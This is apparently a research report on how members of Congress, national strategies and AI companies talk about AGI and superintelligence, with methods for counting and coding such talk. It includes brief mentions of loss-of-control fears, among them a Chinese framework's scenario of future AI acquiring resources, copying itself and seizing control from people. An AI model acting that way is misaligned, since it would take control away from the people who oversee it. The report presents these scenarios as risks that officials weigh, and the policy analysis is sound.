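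Mentions of AGI by members and by witnesses need to be counted separately. Committees invite witnesses to talk about AI, and some of them work for AI companies, so more AGI talk from witnesses shows only that the claims are reaching Congress. More of it from members suggests that they are taking up the claims. Rudra and colleagues separated the speakers with a program that recognises the name at the start of each speaking turn. They checked 5,000 turns by hand and found 94 per cent correct. For the most recent Congress in their data, however, the program got 77 of 500 wrong, mostly by running separate turns together, which can attribute a witness's words to a member.

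Finally, someone reads each passage and codes it, which means recording which of these claims the speaker makes:

1. AGI exists as an idea worth discussing.
2. It is near.
3. It is decisive, so whoever builds it first will dominate.
4. A rival may get it first.
5. Force may be needed to stop the rival.

The coding scheme should include a code for loss of control, since a speaker may fear the AI itself more than any country that owns it. Two people should code each passage separately and a third should settle disagreements, as Hiray and colleagues did when they coded statements about fossil fuels. The passages have to be read because a keyword match can be irrelevant. Of the 1,000 sentences Hiray and colleagues drew that contained an energy-related keyword, 291 were irrelevant, some because the keyword was only part of a committee's name.

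### What can go wrong

In tax hearings, AGI stands for adjusted gross income, so a program that searches every committee's hearings for the abbreviation will mistake many discussions of taxes for mentions of artificial general intelligence.

Printed hearings also contain much besides speech. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), the record of a hearing with the White House science adviser, includes letters and statements from four outside organisations and written answers to five senators. Counting the whole file would attribute a trade association's letter to Congress. *How can I find transcripts on hearings* explains that a witness's prepared statement usually follows the spoken version, so the same sentence can count twice. Hearing titles also recur on covers and in headings. A definition such as "artificial superintelligence, or ASI" counts twice because it contains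 two listed terms. The June 2025 hearing has four such pairs, so its 23 uses amount to 19 separate mentions.

A count also does not capture tone. It gives the same weight to a senator who jokes that superintelligence has been two years away for ten years, a senator who is terrified, and a member who reads out a headline to disagree with it. Coders should mark jokes, denials and quotations, and exclude them from any figure meant to measure acceptance.

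The transcripts also contain errors. In the June 2025 transcript, a line number interrupts both uses of "artificial general intelligence", so a search for the exact phrase finds neither. It also has a witness warning of AI systems that "appear eminent" (he presumably said "imminent") and attributes one of his answers to the congressman questioning him. Unofficial transcripts come out sooner but have their own mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* refers to China's "open way AI strategy", apparently meaning "open-weight", a term for models that anyone can download.

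Late publication distorts recent trends the most. Most hearing transcripts are published two months to two years after the hearing, according to GovInfo, and some are never published, according to ProQuest's *Committee Hearings*. A raw count made in December 2026 would probably show talk of AGI falling in the latest months only because most transcripts from those months were missing. Counting mentions per million words would not fully solve this, since committees that publish quickly may discuss AGI more or less often than those that don't.

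### The China committee's hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party heard testimony from Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Two days later, Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a level of awareness among lawmakers that would have been unthinkable months earlier. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the analyst Peter Wildeford, who considered the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI Congress had ever held. Mowshowitz thought most of the talk was rhetoric about beating China.

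The House Select Committee on the CCP's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), supports both descriptions. It contains "AGI" 11 times, "ASI" and "superintelligence" five times each, and "artificial general intelligence" twice. Of these 23 uses, 16 come from four of the 16 members present and seven from Beall. The table codes what the main speakers said about advanced AI, including two who used none of the terms.

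| Speaker | Listed terms | Near | Decisive | Rival may be first | Force | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (member) | 6 | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Tokuda (member) | 7 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Torres (member) | 2 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Moran (member) | 0 | yes | no | yes | unclear | yes |
| Beall (witness) | 7 | yes, with doubts | no | yes | no | yes |
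| Clark (witness) | 0 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

*All six discussed the idea of AGI or something close to it.*

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, expressed both kinds of worry. He played a film clip of a rogue AI army, warned of China's "all-out push to dominate AGI", and said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was safe. He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and obey human laws.

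Beall told the committee that there were two races. One was with China, for commercial, military and political advantage. He called the other, towards ASI, "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they built. A program that looked for "race" near "ASI" would code this passage as rivalry with China, although Beall was distinguishing the two races. He wanted tighter chip controls and a classified programme to test for dangerous abilities. He also wanted a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

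Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, took up Beall's warning. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether a loss of control in any country could produce an independent AGI that the whole world would have to deal with. She treated China as a possible site of an accident, which gives Americans a reason to want Chinese engineers to succeed at safety.

The New York Democrat Ritchie Torres used only two of the listed terms but gave the strongest statement of the race narrative. He compared the AI race to the race between the United States and Nazi Germany to build the atomic bomb. He said the first country to reach ASI would "likely emerge as the superpower of the 21st century" and set the rules for everyone else. He then argued against repealing clean energy tax credits, because AI needs electricity.

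A raw count combines Tokuda's seven uses and Torres's two into a total of nine, regardless of what each use is about. In one reasonable coding of all 23 uses, 17 concern safety or loss of control, three concern the race with China (both of Torres's and one of Krishnamoorthi's), one of Beall's concerns both, and two concern neither. Another coder might classify a few of these differently, but safety would still be the most common subject by a wide margin, even though the hearing was subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead".

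Most of the talk about an AI race did not mention AGI. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, spoke of a new Cold War and said that leadership in AI might determine the future balance of power. Zach Nunn, another Republican, called AI the Manhattan Project of this generation. Neither used a listed term. At the Senate Commerce hearing that September, Ted Cruz's opening statement called the race with China "existential to the future of the American economy", but none of the senators who made opening statements mentioned AGI or superintelligence. Tokuda had also used the word "existential", but about ASI itself, so a search for that word would not separate fear of losing the race from fear of ASI.

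The fixed list also misses the shortest timeline given in the June hearing. Clark said that powerful AI, comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center", could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. He said "powerful AI" eight times and never said "AGI". Beall, who did say "AGI", said that nobody knew the timeline, though he cited a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI might arrive before people were ready for it.

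Nobody proposed sabotage or force. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest when he asked Beall to name the red line that the United States could not allow China to cross. Beall put it at the point where an AGI-level system could build its own successors. He advised responding with government testing and more technical expertise, though a red line can imply a threat of attack. Mahnken wanted to slow China down, and had earlier recommended combining export controls with other measures. In a discussion of where to put American data centres, he also warned that data centres would become targets.

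Mahnken also worried that China's leaders might start a war because they wrongly believed AI would win it for them. Nunn agreed, and added that Americans, too, needed to be clear about what to expect from AI. Mitre had raised this danger of acting on hype in the Senate three months earlier, but Mahnken and Nunn's concern was about military AI in general and did not depend on AGI.

### How a warning changes when a member repeats it

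Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, told Beall that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, and that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention. He then summarised Beall as saying that losing "this race" could trigger a global crisis, and concluded that "we have got to win."

Beall had said that a crisis could follow if any nation developed ASI, particularly a hostile one such as China. Johnson's summary turned this warning about building ASI at all into a reason to build it first. Johnson probably did not intend the change, since Beall had also talked about winning the commercial race and the two messages were easy to conflate. But it shows how testimony meant to warn officials about a technology can make them worry about a rival. Johnson used none of the listed terms, so a word count would miss the exchange.

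Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found a related pattern in earlier hearings. Leach studied all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony, using thematic analysis, which groups passages by the ideas they express rather than counting words. Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then coded individual statements, most about three lines long, while writing notes on the assumptions about AI that speakers seemed to share.

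Leach identified three common ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American AI carries American values that must prevail over China's. Industry witnesses introduced these ideas and several senators repeated them, often without the witnesses' caveats. Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems could not. At a later hearing Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but said a pause in development was not going to happen.

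The third idea, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is the closest to the race narrative. Speakers in these hearings used it mainly to argue for light regulation. An executive of the chipmaker Nvidia asked senators to balance security concerns against preserving the American lead, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party. Senators could accept these reasons to compete without believing in AGI. The idea of inevitability also weakens the case for preventive action, because if nobody can stop AI, sabotage can at most delay a rival.

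Leach's study is stronger evidence that these ideas were present than of how common they were. A single author did the coding and set out to look for assumptions that favour industry. Leach also regards the promised abilities of AI as hype, a view that is harder to defend after the mathematical results of 2026. The finding that senators dropped witnesses' caveats does not depend on that view, and anyone can check it by comparing the quotations.

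### A survey of every member

Hearings cover only the members who attend them. In January 2026, a user of the forum LessWrong, zroe1, tried to cover all of Congress in *What Washington Says About AGI*. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. Another, GPT-4o, scored the statements for how seriously the member took AGI, how worried the member was about a danger to humanity, and how much the member's views on AGI were driven by competition with China. The China scale ran from 0, meaning China played no part, to 100, meaning it was the only motive.

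The search found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members. Zroe1 judged that roughly 20 took AGI seriously, or about 4 per cent of Congress, and saw no clear partisan split among them. The post lists 21 names with a note on each member's main concern, and sorting the names by these notes gives a less neutral picture:

| Main concern | Members | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
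| Safety | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Safety, with qualifications | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Losing to China | 7 | 1 | 6 |

The qualified cases include Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator more concerned about lost jobs and spiritual harm, and Mike Rounds, a Republican senator concerned about misuse. Counting Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, the two parties are about equally represented on the list, but most of the Democrats fear the technology and most of the Republicans fear losing it to China. With only 21 people, this pattern is only suggestive, but it fits zroe1's broader finding that the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to focus exclusively on China.

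It also means that the number of members who "take AGI seriously" is a poor guide to how many would support drastic action against a rival. At most half of those listed have the relevant fear as a main concern, and some of them may not believe in AGI at all. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is quoted only as saying that AI is likely to be one of the century's most consequential technologies, which many people who think AGI is decades away would accept.

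The list also errs in the other direction. It omits Torres, although he had told a public hearing seven months earlier that the first country to reach ASI would probably become the century's superpower. Tokuda is on the list, but zroe1 noted that her entry rests on very few statements, and the quotation given for her is a question she asked at the same hearing. Krishnamoorthi's quotation also comes from that hearing, so the survey and the hearing are not independent evidence about either of them.

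Zroe1 acknowledged these weaknesses in the post, calling summaries of people's beliefs "inherently subjective and noisy", warning that politicians keep changing their positions, and admitting that an AI wrote much of the code. Zroe1 checked the quotations in the post against their sources and found at least one small mistake in the wider data. Asked about the scoring, zroe1 said the program averaged the probabilities the model gave to different scores, which steadies the results a little, but conceded that the scoring functions were still "pretty noisy". Zroe1 thought that running the scoring again with a more detailed prompt might be more useful than the original post.

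The survey is also nearly a year old and predates most of the events that have since alarmed Congress. In September 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported calls for urgent action. Later that month, two progressive lawmakers proposed a ban on superintelligence (*AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, Roll Call, 2026). A repeat of the survey would almost certainly find more than 21 names.

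### What a full count could settle

Nobody appears to have published a time series of "AGI" or "superintelligence" in congressional hearings through 2026. The closest substitutes are two reports from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) tracks mentions of AI in legislatures and in US congressional committees, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a section on congressional hearings about AI. Both cover AI in general, so a rise in their figures could come from concern about chatbots, deepfakes or electricity prices, and is weak evidence of more attention to AGI. zroe1 put the cost of rerunning the entire survey at about 300 dollars, so money is not much of an obstacle to a better measure.

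A good series would show when the terms spread beyond a few enthusiasts, which committees took them up, and whether members picked them up from witnesses. If the passages were also coded by framing, it would show, for example, whether loss of control overtook the race with China in 2026, or whether the claim of a decisive advantage became common after being rare in June 2025. Recent testimony would need careful reading. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) described a race towards superintelligence to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 and put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. The passage is clearly about a near danger, but he named Anthropic and OpenAI as the racers, not the United States and China.

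Members' private beliefs are much harder to measure. Members ask questions to learn things, but also to make accusations, please supporters and embarrass the other party. Rudra and colleagues could predict a questioner's party from the text of the questions 59 per cent of the time, eight points better than always guessing the larger party, and more than 70 per cent of the time in some committees. A commenter on the LessWrong survey who works in policy warned that some politicians speak fluently about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Comparing statements with votes would help, although a member who takes the problem seriously may still oppose a badly written bill.

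Some of the most candid discussion also takes place outside formal hearings. Rep. Min's office's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's roundtable in April at which each member voiced anxieties about AI, some of them existential. A count restricted to hearings could miss such discussions. Officials would be most likely to raise sabotage or a strike in classified briefings, which leave no public transcript. The absence of any call for force in June 2025 is therefore good evidence about what members were willing to say in public but weak evidence about the advice presidents receive.

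The hardest thing to establish is what causes members to talk about AGI. Krishnamoorthi announced the AGI Safety Act in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken, so the spoken testimony cannot have prompted it. He also mentioned an earlier meeting with Clark, so he could have heard Anthropic's views in a conversation that no transcript records. Members may also have been responding to advances in Chinese AI or in the AI models they could try themselves. A fairer test would compare members of committees that heard a great deal about AGI with colleagues who held similar views on China but heard little. Even that comparison would tend to exaggerate the witnesses' influence, because members seek seats on committees whose subjects already interest them.

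## AGI in national strategies and official documents

A remark in a hearing commits only the speaker, but a national strategy passes through many offices, any of which can object to a phrase, before a leader approves it. Its wording is therefore good evidence of what a government will publicly commit to, but weaker evidence of what its officials privately believe. For each document, it is useful to record whether the text mentions AGI, gives a date for its arrival, calls the technology decisive or names a rival.

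### American strategies

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) does not name AGI. According to ITPro's *Three things you need to know about the US National Security Memorandum*, it focuses mainly on "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance.

The White House attributed recent progress to better algorithms, more efficient hardware and growing investment, much as Aschenbrenner had four months earlier, and saw "little sign" of these trends abating. Aschenbrenner used such trends to predict when AGI would arrive, whereas the White House wrote only that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose" and that nobody can predict technological change with certainty. It warned that the country could lose ground to "strategic competitors", a much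 milder fear than permanent defeat.

Some people in that White House did expect AGI soon. Ben Buchanan, its special adviser on AI, told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable systems would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency, though he didn't love the term AGI. An official text can therefore understate what officials believe. The memorandum also has a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI. If the government had considered sabotage, any discussion of it would more likely be in the annex than in the public text.

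The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and names China, but mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This is close to the diffusion view, in which countries win at AI by spreading it through economies and markets, and there is no single finish line. Trump used the race framing again in November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science. The order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces, describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

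The broader national security and defense strategies discuss AI less, and neither mentions AGI. The National Security Strategy of November 2025 lists AI, biotechnology and quantum computing as fields in which American technology and standards should lead the world. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 treats China as a power to deter and mentions AI mostly in passing, as a technology to adopt.

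In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the "most influential AI power by 2030". The date refers to China's ambition to lead in AI and is not an official AGI timeline. China announced its own 2030 goal in 2017, before the current wave of AGI forecasts.

Congress has been more explicit than the executive branch. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, it told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study systems that could approach or achieve AGI. The committee's work includes forecasting the technology's path, examining what adversaries are doing, and considering how people could override such a system. Under the coding scheme for hearings, this provision counts as treating AGI as an idea worth discussing, but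 not as a claim that AGI is near, because Congress asked the committee to study that question. Members who thought the forecasts were hype could have voted for it as a modest precaution.

In June 2026 Trump replaced the Biden memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its stated aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The memorandum uses the ordinary statutory definition of AI, although this phrase resembles the "decisive strategic advantage" described in AGI forecasts. Most of its instructions concern buying and using existing models. For example, agencies have 120 days to revise their procurement rules so that security staff get models as good as those available to the public. Other instructions cover computing facilities, training and a reserve of outside experts.

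NSPM-11's most direct provision on rivals orders the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI. Officials would need this information to plan an attack on a Chinese laboratory, but also to design export controls or check compliance with a treaty. The memorandum also orders help for American companies in protecting their models and data centres. Like its predecessor, it provides for a classified annex.

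Almost all of these documents would make sense even if AGI were fifty years away. Competition over chips, standards and military software is enough to explain their urgency about AI and China, so they are weak evidence that claims about AGI caused it. The public texts contain no proposals to sabotage or attack a rival's AI programme.

### China's "general-purpose" AI

China's State Council published its guidelines for the AI+ Initiative in August 2025. They never mention AGI, but they set targets for using AI. The government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, and it expects China to have an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. A government could meet all of these targets with systems far less capable than the ones Aschenbrenner described.

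China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, refers cautiously to general AI. Planners wrote of exploring how it might develop and set no date for achieving it. The term they used, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is the usual Chinese for AGI, but English speakers can easily misread it. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* describes something with many uses, so "general-purpose AI" is a closer translation. The phrase can mean a system that equals people at everything, or a versatile model of the kind behind today's chatbots, as opposed to software built for one task.

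Chinese officials have used *tongyong* AI in the more modest sense of "general-purpose AI". In May 2023 the city of Beijing published measures to promote it that dealt largely with computing power, training data and large language models. Translating the term as "AGI" makes such a policy look like a bid for human-level intelligence, while "general-purpose AI" makes it sound like industrial policy. American analysts who already expect a Chinese AGI programme are likely to find "AGI" the natural translation, as Jervis's work on misperception would predict.

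Chinese officials have considered the risks of very advanced AI. In September 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a safety framework that included the risk of future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from people. Danger from the AI itself was also the most common concern behind the AGI language in the American hearing of June 2025. Published plans are poor evidence of secret military research, in China as elsewhere, but China's do not support the claim that Beijing has publicly committed itself to reaching AGI first.

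### Europe's short timeline

The shortest official timeline came from the European Commission. At a budget conference in May 2025, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that when the current EU budget was negotiated, officials expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that they now expected it in 2026. A month earlier, the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan had suggested that the next generation of frontier models could be a leap towards AGI able to match human capabilities. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes both statements as signs that the idea of imminent AGI was gaining acceptance in governments.

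The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind von der Leyen's forecast, and reported that they relied on public statements by the heads of AI companies, including Amodei and Altman. If so, the claim passed from company leaders to the head of the EU's executive with little independent checking. But the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 make the forecast look better than many critics expected.

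But the Commission's policies did not match the forecast. The AI Continent Action Plan proposed "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI, along with measures on data, skills and adoption. Negele and colleagues, who thought AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or possibly earlier, concluded that EU strategies fell short of the pace and scale of global competition and that Europe was not adequately prepared. A leader can repeat a very short timeline without acting as though it were true. The 25-year change in the forecast also gave von der Leyen a good argument for a more flexible budget.

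| Text | Names AGI | Gives a date | Calls it decisive | Names a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US security memorandum, October 2024 | no | no | no | "strategic competitors" |
| US threat assessment, March 2025 | no | 2030, for China's aim to lead in AI | no | China |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | no | no | partly, for AI in general | China |
| US National Security Strategy, November 2025 | no | no | no | China |
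| US defence act for 2026, AGI provision | yes | no | no | adversaries, as a subject of study |
| US National Defense Strategy, January 2026 | no | no | no | China |
| US memorandum NSPM-11, June 2026 | no | no | yes, for AI in general | "any and all adversaries" |
| China's AI+ guidelines, August 2025 | no | 2027, 2030 and 2035, for adoption | no | no |
| China's 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | as "general-purpose" AI | no | no | no |
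| EU AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | yes | no year, but the next generation of models | no | no |
| Von der Leyen's remark, May 2025 | no, "human reasoning" | 2026 | no | no |

*"Names a rival" means that the text presents another state as a competitor or threat in AI or in security generally.*

None of these texts combines AGI, a near date, a decisive advantage and a named rival. The American documents stress the rival, while the European ones stress the timeline. In these documents, then, none of the three governments has made the argument for a strike described in bargaining theory.

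### A comparison of vocabularies

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) studied why governments that all talk about AI safety regulate AI so differently. They built one semantic network each for the EU, the United States and China from official texts of 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A semantic network shows which terms a government uses together, whereas a word count shows only how often it uses each term.

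Their program moved a window of 15 terms along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. Common words share many windows by chance, so the program scored each pair with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

**NPMI = log₂[P(x,y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x,y)**

P(x) and P(y) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and P(x,y) is the share that contains both. Suppose that out of 1,000 windows, 100 contain "safety", 20 contain "robustness" and 10 contain both. Chance alone would produce about two shared windows, so the words occur together five times as often as expected, and the NPMI is about 0.35. A score of zero means no association beyond chance, and 1 means the two terms always appear together. Guo and Zhang removed pairs that scored below zero, but kept some links for essential terms such as "AI" and "safety" if they appeared together often enough.

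Safety was most closely associated with the word "health" in the European texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American ones (0.383) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.242). Guo and Zhang concluded that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a Chinese official who warns about AI *anquan* might mean a faulty product, unrest or a foreign attack.

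Guo and Zhang's evidence is much stronger for Europe than for the United States. In their counts, a word that occurs once in a text falls into 15 successive windows. In the European texts, "health" shares 715 windows with "safety". In the American texts, "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of them shared with "safety", and "reliability", the next closest word, also appears in 15. The finding that Americans understand AI safety as robustness and reliability therefore seems to rest on one use of each word, perhaps in the same sentence. In the Chinese texts, "stability" appears in 135 windows, which suggests about nine uses.

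AGI is not among the roughly 50 terms that Guo and Zhang list for each government. The European list includes "general-purpose AI", with 216 uses, but in the AI Act this is a legal category for versatile models, many of them already on the market. Counting it as a synonym for AGI would greatly exaggerate the EU's interest in AGI, and the Chinese term *tongyong* causes the same confusion. "China", "race" and "competition" are also missing from the American list, although they are prominent in the security strategies. The American vocabulary is mostly about privacy, discrimination and harm, so the study is better evidence about how governments regulate AI than about how they view rivals.

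This also weakens Guo and Zhang's broadest argument. They reason that the three governments are not competing over a single asset, because each governs a different object under the same name. But Washington can worry about biased hiring software and Beijing about online content while both compete for the same advanced chips. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe an ideal that officials may not enforce, and that their sample covers only 2023 to 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, so one of the main American texts stopped being policy during that period.

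### When "super intelligence" became a name for AI

On 22 September 2026 President Trump announced that official documents would call AI "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026). He told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026). He then held a poll on his social network, in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. A week after the speech he signed an order requiring executive agencies to use the new term, or "SI", in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order exempted existing rules, contracts and grants.

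The order defines super intelligence the way federal law already defines artificial intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the law, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people, and so could include a program that recommends films. NSPM-11 used the same statutory definition for "AI" three months earlier, so the government changed the name without changing what it refers to. The White House argued that modern systems had outgrown the old term, which is a claim about ability, but it did not forecast when AI would far exceed people.

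The change makes a simple word count misleading. Suppose that in the year before the order, an agency's documents contain 200 uses of "AI" and two of "superintelligence" in the older sense, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The year after, they contain 50 uses of "AI", 150 of "super intelligence" as a new name for AI, and four of "superintelligence" in the older sense. A search for both spellings would show a 77-fold increase, from two to 154. But references to ordinary AI would have stayed at 200, and mentions of AI far beyond human ability, the idea that matters for threat perception, would only have doubled.

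Spelling helps a little, because the order uses two capitalised words and the industry usually writes one. But journalists and officials mix the forms, and the two sound identical in speech, so the spelling in a transcript depends on who typed it. A better test is to replace the phrase with "artificial intelligence" and see whether the meaning of the sentence changes.

| Passage | Same meaning with "AI"? | Code |
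|---|---|---|
| State Department calls Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" | yes | new name for AI |
| Energy Department announces awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science" | yes | new name for AI |
| Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders propose banning superintelligence | no | older sense |
| Trump says of the technology that "sometimes it might be too super" | unclear | ambiguous |

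The proposal by Casar and Sanders became public the day after Trump's announcement, and Roll Call described its target as one type of AI, so both senses were in use in Washington that week. Trump's remark on 4 December is harder to classify. He was defending the new name but added that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", which could be a joke or a real worry about powerful systems. A coder should report ambiguous passages separately and give results with and without them.

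Reading every passage may be impractical because the new term is spreading fast. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders staff to call AI 'super intelligence'*, report that a State Department cable extended it to emails, speeches and official titles. Researchers can read a random sample instead. If a search found 5,000 uses and coders judged that 12 of a random 200 had the older sense, the estimated share would be 6 per cent, or about 300 uses. With a sample that small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 135 to 465, so a modest change from one year to the next could be due to sampling error.

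Federal agencies can be compared with institutions the order doesn't cover. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the term "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model at or near the "high bar" of superintelligence. If mentions of superintelligence rose sharply in federal agencies but not in Congress or California, the new name would be the likely reason, whereas a rise in all three would be better explained by real interest in superintelligence. But Lieu was guessing about his colleagues, and members loyal to Trump may adopt the president's term.

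Counts of "AGI" are more reliable across the whole period, since Trump's order did not redefine the term. The older term "AI" still appears in federal documents. Giella found it four times on the Pax Silica page and in the names of six of the 12 Energy Department science projects listed in one announcement. A study of how agencies discuss ordinary AI therefore has to count both the old and new names, or interest will falsely appear to collapse in October 2026.

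The relabelling could also affect threat perception abroad. A Chinese analyst who reads that the State Department has a flagship effort on super intelligence might conclude that Washington has adopted the goal that OpenAI and Aschenbrenner describe. Checking the order's definition would correct the mistake. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) also reports that some American experts consider the name more aspirational than accurate. But a foreign official who already believes that the United States wants to dominate through AI has little reason to look up the definition, and a president's repeated use of the phrase would seem to confirm the belief.

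## What company and lobbying records show

Company leaders supplied much of the language that officials used in these hearings and speeches, and most of those leaders wanted something from the same officials. A company seeking a permit or a looser rule normally has to show that the public will benefit. If it can argue instead that China will win unless officials grant its request, the request becomes a matter of national security, and anyone who objects appears to be helping a rival. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that this was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

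### What a company can gain

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, finds the argument most noticeable in disputes over antitrust, data privacy and public money for AI. Companies have also used it to seek faster approval of data centres and power supplies, and permission to train models on copyrighted works.

Defence suppliers stand to gain contracts when military spending on AI rises. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the military, cited China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's annual request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale signed a $249 million deal in 2022. The budget might have grown without their lobbying, since the defence secretary was already warning of China's AI ambitions in 2019.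 In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Scale's Alexandr Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War".

Rivalry with China is enough to support all these requests even if AGI is decades away, but a short timeline makes them more urgent. Suppose that a safety law would delay a company's models by six months. That is 2.5 per cent of a contest with China that lasts twenty years, but 25 per cent of one that AGI settles in two. The delay looks more damaging in the shorter contest, so a company fighting the law has a reason to say that AGI is close, whether or not it believes this. Saying so can also hurt the company's case, because a legislator who expects superhuman systems in two years has a stronger reason to demand safety tests now.

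### From the "AGI Manhattan Project" to the AI Action Plan

In the earliest case, Altman privately warned US intelligence officials, from 2017 on, of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that OpenAI would need public money to match. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which retells the *New Yorker*'s report, he made the claim repeatedly, and when officials pressed him for a source he replied, "I've heard things." Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

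Officials asked for a source, and the one who called Altman's claim a sales pitch had looked into it first. Futurism takes the official to mean that Altman had made it all up, which goes further than the quoted words. China did publish a plan that year to lead the world in AI by 2030, so Altman may have been passing on an exaggerated account of something real. Intelligence agencies are unusually well placed to test a claim about a secret foreign programme, but they have no comparable way to test a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2027.

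Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate about Chinese competition in April 2018 without mentioning AGI. Senators had summoned him after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He described Chinese technology companies as "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if Congress restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government. His notes for the hearing, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), also included a reply to any proposal to break up Facebook: American technology companies were a "key asset for America", and a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones. Facebook was therefore using China to resist regulation more than four years before ChatGPT made AGI a common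 subject in Washington.

In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. It paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had made the same argument in an essay against AI safety regulation, where he called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk that AI poses. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. It is unclear whether the warning about China influenced his decision.

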